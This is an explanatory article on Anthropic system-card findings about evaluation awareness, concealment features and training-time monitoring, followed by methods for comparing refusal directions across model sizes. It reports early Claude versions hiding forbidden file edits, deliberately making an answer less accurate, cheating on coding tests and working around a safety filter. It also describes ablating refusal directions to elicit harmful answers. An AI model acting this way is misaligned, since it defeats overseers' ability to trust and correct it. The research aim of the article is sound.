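With each new Claude model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing how it tested the model. Three of these cards, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), include measurements of the model's internals. According to Anthropic's behavioural tests, each of these models was better aligned than its predecessors as well as more capable. The internal measurements mainly help judge how far to trust those tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic changed its methods between cards, so the measurements don't form a trend.

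### The features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model made remarks or refusals showing this awareness in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, a Claude model that acts out risky scenarios with the model under test. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own scenarios and found unprompted remarks about testing in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the older ones, so the ability was apparently not new.

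To see what had changed inside the model, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training. Researchers then ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation grew between an early snapshot and the final model. On tests of misalignment, the ten features that grew most included several for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety and the rationalist movement, an online community that often discusses AI safety.

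The fake-content feature grew most on the synthetic honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. For these, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the growth can't come from the model writing that it suspects a test. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary web text.

Other features became less active on the honeypots, including one for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic considers this a sign of genuine improvement. The comparison therefore suggests that the model had become both better aligned and quicker to treat a test as unreal.

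A second method exaggerates the difference between two models. It changes the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, setting α to 1 produces a score of 5. With this amplification, the model described honeypots as tests more often and earlier in its response. In one scenario, the amplified model wrote that the situation seemed designed to put it under pressure, while ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the ordinary model may recognize tests without saying so. This evidence is fairly weak, because amplification can turn a slight tendency into an outright statement.

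### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Sonnet 4.5 rarely misbehaved when it said it was in a test. Excluding those runs would solve the problem only if the model always said when it thought it was being tested, so Anthropic's researchers steered it away from 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to test awareness. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

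| Test | Stated awareness, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions with steering | Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less, but only some of the directions led to misaligned actions when steered this way. Steering ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and led to no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour came from steering these particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement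 over earlier models.

The research sabotage results support that conclusion better than the honeypot results do. With 100 honeypot prompts, the difference between 8 or 9 misaligned actions and 11 could easily be chance, but the research sabotage gap, a few percent against more than 40%, is too large to be easily explained that way. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the Sonnet 4 figures come from the model without steering. If Sonnet 4 also behaved better when it suspected a test, steering would have raised its rate too. But steering away from one direction at a time probably leaves Sonnet 4.5 with some ability to recognize tests, so its rates in convincing situations could be higher than the table shows.

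It's also unclear why the steered model misbehaves. In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has improperly shared trade secrets with students. It can delete the evidence before a compliance check. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to do so, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic steered it towards treating the exchange as an ordinary conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have made it reason less well.

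Before steering, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often than the final model and occasionally misbehaved. Steering removed nearly all its remarks about tests and increased its misaligned actions more than the final model's, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Training after that snapshot therefore seems to have made good behaviour less dependent on recognizing a test. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the final model may just have had more practice with them, which wouldn't show that its values carry over to unfamiliar situations.

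Anthropic also steered the model during 50 of the auditor's scenarios. In one, the model ran mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo and learned that toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. Without steering, it called the scenario a test and refused to take part. With the fake-content feature suppressed, it kept maximizing production even after a clinic reported 47 poisoned patients. Across the scenarios, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading situations but didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. Its scores for concerning behaviour never exceeded those of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

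### Do the features predict ordinary behaviour?

Steering can show that a direction changes behaviour, but not how much the direction matters without steering. To study the model's unsteered behaviour, Anthropic collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and checked whether the four features that had grown in training predicted what the model did. The researchers had to use the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that it produced too few responses without such mentions.

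The features were modestly good at separating responses that mentioned a test from those that did not. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. When the researchers used activations from the prompts alone, the predictions were weaker still. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour between responses.

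The test-awareness features may have reduced misbehaviour more than their weak predictive power suggests. A feature that is about equally active in every response can't predict which ones go wrong, even if it reduces misbehaviour in all of them. The analysis therefore doesn't show how much test awareness contributed to the model's overall good record. It also provides little evidence about the final Sonnet 4.5, where the features were more active.

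### Claude Opus 4.5 and the change in training

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of encouraging test awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) states that the model was never trained on honeypot-like scenarios. Its training included user requests in which unethical behaviour would be a convenient solution, but not the autonomous scenarios that Anthropic uses for testing. The model's results on those scenarios are therefore better evidence that good behaviour carries over to new settings.

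Those results were good overall. Across about 1,800 automated investigations, the score for misaligned behaviour was more than 60% lower than for Opus 4.1 and significantly lower than for Claude Haiku 4.5, the previous best. The change in training was less successful at reducing test awareness. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot, remarks about testing appeared in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But the snapshot was two to three percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 when asked to tell tests from real use, and the remarks became more common during the rest of training, until they were about as frequent as Sonnet 4.5's.

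Anthropic also compared snapshots of Opus 4.5, using a new autoencoder with about 3 million features. On a blackmail test and a test about framing someone for a crime, a feature for storytelling prose grew the second most. On the blackmail test, a feature for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions was among the ten that shrank the most. Anthropic says the significance of these changes is unclear, but suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as low-stakes fiction. If so, the storytelling feature reflects a form of test awareness, despite its label. The drop in the refusal feature, viewed alone, might suggest that safety was weakening, although Opus 4.5's overall behaviour had improved.

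The researchers also tracked a hand-picked set of features on reinforcement learning transcripts. The features for test awareness and deception did not increase substantially. However, those transcripts involve different situations from the blackmail scenarios, so this result doesn't contradict the idea that the model came to see the blackmail scenarios as fiction.

Suppressing test awareness had a smaller effect in Opus 4.5:

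- In the automated audits, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, but random features had a similar, weaker effect.
- In the research sabotage and framing tests, behaviour didn't change.
- In the blackmail test, misaligned actions rose slightly with some directions and not with random features.
- In tests of sycophancy and of cooperation in deceiving users, some directions made the model behave worse and some made it behave better. Random features sometimes had effects just as large.

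Anthropic judges that test awareness influences Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the two sets of experiments are "not apples-to-apples comparable". The researchers used somewhat different directions and tests for the two models. They also set the steering strength for Opus 4.5 at a quarter of the average length of the activations, whereas they had tuned it by trial and error for Sonnet 4.5. The smaller effect could therefore be partly due to these differences in method. Still, random features had similar effects in several tests, which suggests that test awareness explains little of Opus 4.5's good behaviour in those tests.

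### What the internals revealed about concealment

A useful internal finding about Opus 4.5 came about by accident. An auditor asked an early snapshot about the state of interpretability research and returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability work in a scandal. The model ignored the results and wrote a summary from its existing knowledge, as if the search had turned up nothing unusual. While it wrote, features for "ignoring prompt injections" and "holding back one's true thoughts" were active. Developers train models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads.

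Anthropic then found the same pattern in several training transcripts. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters, and the feature for holding back its thoughts was active again. Training meant to protect the model from attackers had apparently taught it to treat its own silence as concealment from the user. A test that scored only the model's output would presumably have counted the answer as a success. A feature for fraud and deception was also active during harmless role-play. Anthropic doesn't regard either finding as a sign of widespread misalignment, but thinks the training behind them could have led to more concerning behaviour in later models if nobody had noticed.

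For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned this kind of search into routine monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the procedure:

- Researchers chose concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks, evaluation awareness and distress, and identified features for each.
- They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation of each feature.
- They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% of a reference set.
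- A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception.
- Researchers reviewed the most concerning groups themselves.

In one flagged transcript, the model had a task that involved deleting files, but the researchers had accidentally given it no deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it considered doing so. Anthropic is concerned that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company never trained the model directly on feature activations, which avoids Yudkowsky's worry about teaching a system to evade detection. But it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, which may create a weaker pressure to evade detection, since problems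 the monitoring misses are less likely to be fixed.

The monitoring also helped interpret some serious incidents. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview did things they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. One version accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method. It then worked on the problem separately and wrote in its reasoning that its final answer should not be too accurate. Another version found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history.

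During these episodes, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic concludes that these versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear. It found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version.

Another episode shows how hard it is to infer intentions from feature labels. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then planned a version in which the user would add the setting later. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but a second technique, which translates activations into English, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. According to Anthropic, the features show that the model registered that it was getting around a check, but not that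 it considered this wrong.

In steering experiments on an early version, features for transgression made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because they sometimes made the model more cautious. Directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while directions for negative emotions or careful thinking made them less likely. A rise in transgression features between generations could therefore mean that a model breaks more rules or that it detects them more often.

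Anthropic also found that some of these behaviours became more common during training after the base stage, but that many were already present in the base model.

### How a better-aligned model can carry more risk

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on "essentially every dimension we can measure", but also says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company has released. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may expose clients to more danger overall because they hire the guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places.

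The argument is that capability adds risk in three ways. A capable model does more damage when it acts badly. It also often uses methods that users find hard to follow, which makes casual oversight more difficult. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more freedom and supervise it less.

These effects can outweigh better alignment. Suppose an old model handles a million tasks, misbehaves in 10 of them, and does one unit of harm each time it misbehaves. The new model misbehaves in 2 of every million tasks, but it handles five million tasks and does four units of harm each time it misbehaves. The new model does 40 units of harm in total, compared with 10 for the old model, even though it is one-fifth as likely to misbehave on any one task.

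Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Part of the evidence that the model is well aligned comes from earlier Claude models. If they had pursued dangerous goals, Anthropic would expect to have seen signs by now, and a similar training process should produce a similar model. Anthropic gives this evidence less weight than before, because Mythos Preview is a larger jump in capability over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier releases were over theirs. A capability gap also weakens the evidence from Anthropic's experiments on deliberately misaligned models, which used the much less capable Sonnet 4.

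Even if good values carried over perfectly from one model generation to the next, risk could rise as people gave models harder and less supervised work. Anthropic attributes the increase in risk to greater capability and the new uses it makes possible, and says alignment has not worsened.

The incidents themselves are less reassuring, because they tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, which were hard to imitate in the automated audits. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally. The model's good behaviour in tests had not fully carried over to a setting that its new abilities had opened up. Proponents of the thesis would expect this, but optimists can reply that people stayed involved and corrected the problem, since Anthropic adjusted the training several times and has not seen such severe misbehaviour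 in the final version.

### How much the series shows about pace

The table uses two capability tests. In SHADE-Arena, researchers instruct a model to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor that can read its reasoning. CyberGym measures how often a model reproduces known security flaws in real software.

| Model | Capability | Behavioural alignment | Internal measurement | Method compared with earlier card |
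|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | SHADE-Arena: 1.5% success | Misaligned behaviour more than 50% below Sonnet 4 | Features for fake and fictional content grew; suppressing test awareness led to misaligned actions on up to 8–9% of honeypots | First card of the three; autoencoder on the middle layer, steering strength set by trial and error |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | SHADE-Arena: 7.7% success | Misaligned behaviour more than 60% below Opus 4.1 | Features for storytelling and prompt injection grew; suppressing test awareness had slight or mixed effects | Changed: new autoencoder, fixed steering strength, different auditor and a larger set of scenarios |
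| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | CyberGym: 0.83, up from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 | Best on nearly every measure | Features for concealment were active when early versions broke rules | Changed: autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model, large-scale monitoring of training, much of it on early versions |

The scores in the capability column aren't on a single scale. SHADE-Arena measures skill at covert sabotage, and Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's 1.5% to failures of the monitor. The two behaviour percentages can't be combined either, because Anthropic compared each model with a different predecessor. It had also replaced Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and grader, and increased the number of scenarios from about 400 to about 600.

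The internal measurements are most reliable within one system card, where Anthropic uses the same autoencoder on an early snapshot and the final model. These comparisons show how training changed one model, but they don't show what changed as models became more capable. The features of one card's autoencoder may not match those of the next card's, and the cards include no comparable internal measurement of a skill.

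Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models. It chose which features to investigate and label, and its own models did much of the auditing and grading. An early version of an open-source audit, which used models from several developers as auditors and graders, supported the behavioural results for Sonnet 4.5, which scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute also tested behaviour, but outsiders cannot repeat the internal experiments without access to the weights.

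Anthropic publishes some results that reflect badly on its models. For example, when it gave Opus 4.5 impossible coding tasks and explicitly told it not to cheat, the model cheated 35% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.5. Instruction-following on this test got worse while the overall alignment score improved.

Across the series, measured misbehaviour mostly fell as capability rose, and suppressing test awareness in the two 2025 models did not erase the improvement. To find out whether good behaviour depends less on test awareness with each generation, Anthropic could give all three models the same unfamiliar scenarios, suppress test awareness to the same degree in each, and report how much misbehaviour rises. Running the same procedure on coding or maths problems would show how much of any rise came from the steering itself.

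## Making measurements comparable across model size and architecture

Anthropic's readings from three Claude models don't form a trend, partly because the company changed its methods between system cards. Even with a fixed method, differences between models would be hard to interpret. If one model complies after researchers remove one refusal direction and a larger model complies only after they remove three, the larger model's refusals may be more robust. The larger model may also just have more dimensions for representing refusal, different safety training data, or a higher refusal rate before any directions are removed. Researchers can correct for each of these differences, but each correction rests on an assumption.

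### Corrections for size and structure

A wider residual stream has space for more directions that barely interfere with each other. Two random directions in a stream of width d typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.8/√d, which is 0.018 at a width of 2,048 and 0.011 at 5,120. The usual correction is to divide the number of refusal directions by the width, which assumes that refusal should take up a constant share of the space. But if refusal is a simple on-off switch, it might need only one direction at any width, and dividing would make it seem to shrink as models grow. Width is also only a rough measure of usable space, since activations may use only a few of the dimensions, as Reblitz-Richardson found.

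The usual control, ablating random directions, is easy to pass. Ablating one random direction from an activation of width 4,096 removes, on average, 1/4,096 of its squared length, while ablating a refusal direction may remove far more. A harder control would ablate directions unrelated to refusal along which the activations vary as much as they do along the refusal direction.

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers use relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds to layer 20 of 40. This assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of the layers in every model, which may be false if refusal depends on a small group of layers. Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, steered a 28-layer DeepSeek model by altering its middle layers. Altering two layers worked clearly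 better than altering one, and altering more did not improve the result further. A researcher who sampled every fourth layer could miss a group that small.

Tokenizers split text differently, so a response depth of five tokens may cover five words in one model and three in another. Researchers can count words or characters instead, or match stretches of text as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for their crosscoder. However, safety training acts on tokens, and refusal is often easiest to measure at the template tokens just before a reply, which have no matching text in another model.

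In a mixture-of-experts model, the safety-critical share of the weights depends on which weights are counted. Suppose a model has 60 billion weights but uses only 12 billion for any one token. If refusal fails after someone deletes 600 million of those active weights, the safety-critical share is 1% of the whole model or 5% of the active part. Researchers usually report both figures, but the active part changes from prompt to prompt, so the 5% figure depends on the test set.

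### Corrections for training and starting behaviour

Differences in safety data are harder to remove. The cleanest correction is to give base models of every size the same safety training. But the results then describe the researchers' own models rather than the ones developers released, and training that suits a small model may work poorly on a large one. To control for distillation, researchers can exclude small models that learned from larger ones, but only if developers disclose how they trained their models.

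Models also differ in how often they refuse before anyone alters them, as the Qwen 3 models did in Winninger's tests. One correction uses the rate of harmful answers before and after ablation to count only the refusals that the ablation removed:

share removed = (rate after − rate before) / (100 − rate before)

Ablating one direction cut the smallest Qwen 3 model's refusal rate from 80% to 27%, removing 66% of its refusals. But a lax model probably refuses only the most blatant requests, so this percentage compares models on different requests. Testing only requests that every model refuses would solve that problem but make the test easy. Labunets instead matched the models by stopping each one's training when it reached a similar refusal rate.

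The most ambitious correction translates one model's activation space into another's. A researcher could take a refusal direction from a small model, translate it, and test whether it controls refusal in a large one. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to translate directions for sycophancy and other traits from Llama to Qwen. The translation worked even though none of the original directions had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any Llama feature in the crosscoder's dictionary, so the crosscoder had not simply memorized them.

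A linear map from a small model's 2,048-dimensional space into a large model's 5,120-dimensional space can reach a subspace of at most 2,048 dimensions. It can't find a refusal direction outside that subspace, and a study of growth most needs to find new directions. Mapping from the large model to the small one and examining what gets lost would help, although a poor map also loses information.

### A worked example with Qwen 3

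The measurement here is the smallest number of refusal directions Winninger had to remove before a model gave harmful answers to at least half of the requests. The widths come from the models' published configuration files.

| Model | Width | Directions needed | Directions per 1,000 of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 2,048 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2,560 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4,096 | 3 (2 not tested) | 0.73 |
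| Qwen 3 14B | 5,120 | Not reached with 5 | At least 1.17 |

The 14B model's entry should be a lower bound of six directions, or 1.17 per 1,000, rather than "5", because it might need six directions or sixty, or might never pass 50% by this method. Leaving the model out would be wrong, because refusal seems most firmly held in the models that a method can't break.

Dividing by width weakens the trend but doesn't remove it. From the smallest model to the largest, the raw count rises at least sixfold and the share of width at least 2.4-fold. However, the share falls between the first two models. If two directions would have been enough for the 8B model, its share would be 0.49 per 1,000 dimensions, the same as the 1.7B model's. The rise would then depend entirely on the 14B model, whose unexplained drop in exam score already makes its result doubtful. The threshold also affects the comparison,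 since at 55% instead of 50%, the 4B model might need three directions, or 1.17 per 1,000 dimensions, which is more than the 8B model.

The count also has a meaning specific to this method. Winninger removes the first direction fully and the later ones only partly, in proportion to their estimated importance, to limit damage to the model's other abilities. Removing "five directions" therefore takes away less than five whole directions. Winninger also chose the algorithm's starting point by testing it on the 8B model alone, so the method may suit that size best.

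If a scaling law is fitted to these four models, with six directions entered for the 14B model, the count grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.89, but the usual 95% interval for the exponent runs from −0.25 to 2.03. With parameter count as a proxy for capability, Canale's rule would return "undetermined". Dividing the count by width gives an exponent of 0.44, with an interval from −0.47 to 1.35.

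The estimate also depends on the value nobody measured. If the 14B model needed 20 directions, the exponent for the raw count would be 1.37 instead of 0.89. If the 8B model needed two and the 14B model were left out, the share of width would not grow at all. Even the wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat each count as exact and the four models as independent. All four are Qwen 3 models, so a perfect fit would still describe only that family. Winninger suggests that a study with a much wider range of sizes might find a scaling law, which is a fair conclusion from four models.

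### One, five or twenty dimensions

Other methods give different counts for the same models. The next table uses the same 50% threshold and all the methods that Winninger ran with several directions.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winninger's own | 1 | 1 | 3 | More than 5 |
| Refusal cones | 1 | 1 | More than 5 | Not tested |
| One direction per topic | 1 | 3 | More than 5 | More than 5 |

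All three methods suggest that refusal is harder to remove from the larger models, but they differ on where the change begins. The cone search also differs slightly from the other two tests, because Winninger had to switch off the models' reasoning while searching. The search needs replies that begin with a recognizable refusal or agreement, and Qwen 3's replies do not begin that way when reasoning is on.

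The range across studies is wider, from one direction in the work of Arditi and colleagues, to five-dimensional cones in that of Wollschläger and colleagues, to about twenty dimensions in that of Bunin and colleagues. Bunin and colleagues rotate activations instead of removing anything. They learn a subspace and a rotation from training examples, then rotate the part of the activation inside the subspace and leave the rest unchanged. For example, if the activation is (3, 4, 5) and the subspace covers the first two entries, a quarter turn gives (−4, 3, 5), which has the same length.

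They then varied the size of the subspace in the DeepSeek model, which has a width of 3,584, and had a safety classifier score the replies from 1 (safe) to 4 (harmful). The average was 2.62 without steering, and rotating activations in two dimensions hardly changed it. The score reached 3.67 at 20 dimensions in one version of the method and 3.64 at 35 in the other, then stayed level up to 300. Shifting the model's activations along a single optimized direction scored 3.55. The number of dimensions needed to control this model's refusals therefore depends on the method, with shifting requiring one and rotating about 20.

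The methods measure different things. Ablation measures how few directions someone must remove, a cone measures how large a region contains only directions that work, and a rotation measures how much freedom an optimizer needs. Bunin and colleagues describe their result as evidence of what is sufficient for control, not what is necessary, and their two versions reached different solutions in the same model.

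The choice of method can change the number of dimensions twentyfold, from one to twenty, while the widths of the four Qwen 3 models differ by a factor of only 2.5. Dividing by width corrects only for the difference in width. In a model of width 3,584, one, five and twenty dimensions are 0.03%, 0.14% and 0.56% of the space, which is still a twentyfold range.

### The Alignment Quality Index

Another approach is to give up counting and summarize a model in a single score. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, proposed the Alignment Quality Index in June 2025. It measures how separately safe and unsafe content clusters in a model's activations. For each text, they combine the activations from all layers into one weighted average:

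pooled activation = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

Here h₁ to h_L are the activations at the L layers. The weights α add up to 1, and training chooses them to push safe and unsafe texts apart. The index then combines two older measures of clustering:

AQI = λ × (1 / XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI

The Xie–Beni index (XBI) is the average squared distance of the points from their own cluster's centre, divided by the squared distance between the centres. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. Borah and colleagues describe XBI as a local measure and CHI as a global one. They set λ to 0.5 by default.

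With only two clusters, however, the two measures carry the same information. Suppose two safe texts have pooled activations of 0 and 2, and two unsafe ones have 5 and 7. The centres are 1 and 6, every point is 1 away from its centre, and XBI is 1/25, so 1/XBI is 25. CHI works out at 12.5. If each point were twice as far from its centre, both numbers would fall to a quarter of their size. In general, for N texts divided equally between safe and unsafe,

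CHI = (N − 2) / 4 × (1 / XBI)

With 1,000 texts, CHI is about 250 times as large as 1/XBI and makes up more than 99% of the unscaled score. That score also grows with the number of texts. Borah and colleagues rescale their results to lie between 0 and 1, so the final numbers depend on how they rescale. Their appendix instead defines the index as a weighted geometric mean, which would rank models in the same order but give them different scores.

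The main test covered three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat with different training, and one of them again under adversarial prompts. The index was 0.85 after preference training, 0.78 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, 0.65 after training on ordinary conversations without safety data, and 0.40 under attack. GPT-4's ratings of behaviour gave the same order. When the researchers gave the preference-trained version more training on ordinary chat data, its index fell from 0.85 to 0.68 but its behavioural rating hardly changed. The index suits this kind of comparison best because width, depth and tokenizer all stay the same.

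Even there, the score may reflect subject matter. The safe prompts come mostly from MMLU and include questions such as which planet is called the Red Planet, while the unsafe ones are requests for slurs or bomb-making instructions. A model with no safety training could probably separate these by topic. Winninger avoided this by pairing each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a request to steal credit card data with a request to secure it. Simple probes were more than 95% accurate on a narrower, mostly English dataset but much less accurate on Winninger's paired set, which covers four languages.

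The evidence about scale comes from the appendix, which also covers the GPT-NeoX, Mistral and Gemma families and a mixture-of-experts model. Borah and colleagues report that the index holds up better in larger models after further training or an attack. But one table gives all five models, from TinyLlama to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the same score of 0.91 before an attack, while in another the score on unaltered prompts rises from 0.58 for TinyLlama to 0.81 for the largest model. The appendix also contains leftover citation marks from a chatbot, which suggests that nobody checked it carefully.

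Borah and colleagues warn that scores are not directly comparable across model families. They recommend comparing a model with its earlier self, ranking it against a reference group, or calibrating the index against judges' ratings of behaviour. Calibration would make the index depend on the behaviour it was supposed to check. No independent replication seems to exist. *AlignMerge* (2025) uses its own version of the index in a method for merging models, but does not test the original results.

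### A minimum design for a study across scale

A credible study could avoid most of these corrections by measuring refusal and a skill in the same models with the same method. If the number of refusal directions grows as N^a and the number for arithmetic as N^b, their ratio grows as N^(a − b). Dividing both counts by width leaves the ratio unchanged, so the researcher doesn't need to decide whether width matters. At a minimum, the study would need to:

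- Use at least five sizes spanning a hundredfold range, as Canale recommends, from a family whose small models did not learn from its large ones.
- Give every base model the same safety data and recipe, and report how often each model refuses before any intervention.
- Use harmful and harmless requests that match in topic and wording, and choose layers on a separate set of requests.
- Remove directions fully and one at a time, and record a lower bound if general ability falls by a set amount before refusal does.
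- Repeat the count with a second method, and with control directions along which activations vary as much.
- Apply all of this to arithmetic, and fix the thresholds and the comparison rule in advance.

A second family would then show whether the result holds beyond one developer.

Even this design may be too small to show that alignment keeps pace. If the counts scattered around their trend as much as they do in Qwen 3, five sizes with one training run each would narrow the uncertainty in an exponent from about ±1.1 to ±0.4. To conclude "keeps pace", Canale requires the whole interval to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the uncertainty can be at most ±0.1. Reaching that would take about six training runs per size, assuming that the scatter comes from chance differences between runs. If the scatter comes from real differences between the sizes, the study would need more sizes, not more runs.

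## Checking that an internal measurement means what it seems to mean

Even if researchers correct a measurement for width, layers and training data, it may still measure the wrong thing. A label such as "refusal", "honesty" or "test awareness" is a hypothesis about what the measurement captures, and it can be wrong in several well-documented ways.

### When a probe or direction tracks something else

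A probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses, as some probes on Llama 2's attention heads seem to have done. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), lists this as a general weakness of probes. They detect correlations rather than causes, so a probe can learn any pattern that accompanies the label in its training data. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by ablating the direction that the probe reads and seeing whether behaviour changes.

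Probes can also stop working as a model trains. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to models during training. Within 1,500 more steps, the probes performed near chance, although the information was still in the activations. Multiplying the new activations by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector fully restored the probes' performance. A researcher who used one old probe to track a value throughout training might report that the value had faded when only its representation had changed. Fitting a new probe to each snapshot would reveal the mistake.

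A direction found with one kind of input can fail on another, as proposed truth directions often have. Suppose a researcher finds a "truth" direction by comparing statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". People write the true statements more often, so the direction may track familiarity rather than truth. Testing it on popular misconceptions would distinguish the two, because misconceptions are familiar but false.

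*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with an honesty direction. The researchers trained models to have a hidden habit, such as flattering users, and to avoid admitting it. They computed the direction from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, then gave an auditing agent (a language model acting as an investigator) each model's answers with and without the direction added to its activations. The agent identified the habit in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. The extra output may have distracted the agent, but a direction that made models more honest should have helped. Before relying on a direction, researchers should test it on inputs unlike those they built it from.

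### When an intervention or a label misleads

An intervention may change behaviour by damaging the model, as random ablation apparently did to the smallest Qwen 3 model. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the intervention with random directions and testing whether the model still writes fluently.

These checks matter most when the evidence is that a behaviour disappeared. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to pursue three odd objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional brand of mousse. Suppressing the features behind each objective cut the behaviour from 100% to 0% on average, and it stayed at 0% on matched control prompts. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also stop showing these behaviours, so the 0% results alone don't rule out that suppression damaged the model.

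An interpretation of an internal feature is more convincing if it correctly predicts the specific new behaviour that results from changing that feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as its standard. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Simply damaging the model would be unlikely to make it name the correct capital of a different state.

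Most feature labels are never tested this way. Usually a person or a model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label, which researchers then score by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can score well by describing something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature tracks. The "storytelling" feature in Claude Opus 4.5 may be an example, if it tracked suspicion that a scenario was invented. To check, researchers could compare its activity on an openly fictional story and on an implausible business email.

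All these checks become less informative if developers have trained the model against the measurement. The model may learn to produce a good reading without having the property the reading was supposed to indicate. Researchers can guard against this by keeping some measurements out of training and checking whether they agree with the ones used in training.

### Models with a planted answer

Nobody knows the hidden objectives of an ordinary model, if it has any, so researchers test their tools on models whose hidden objectives they know. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders and analysis of the training data.

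*AuditBench* extends this to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

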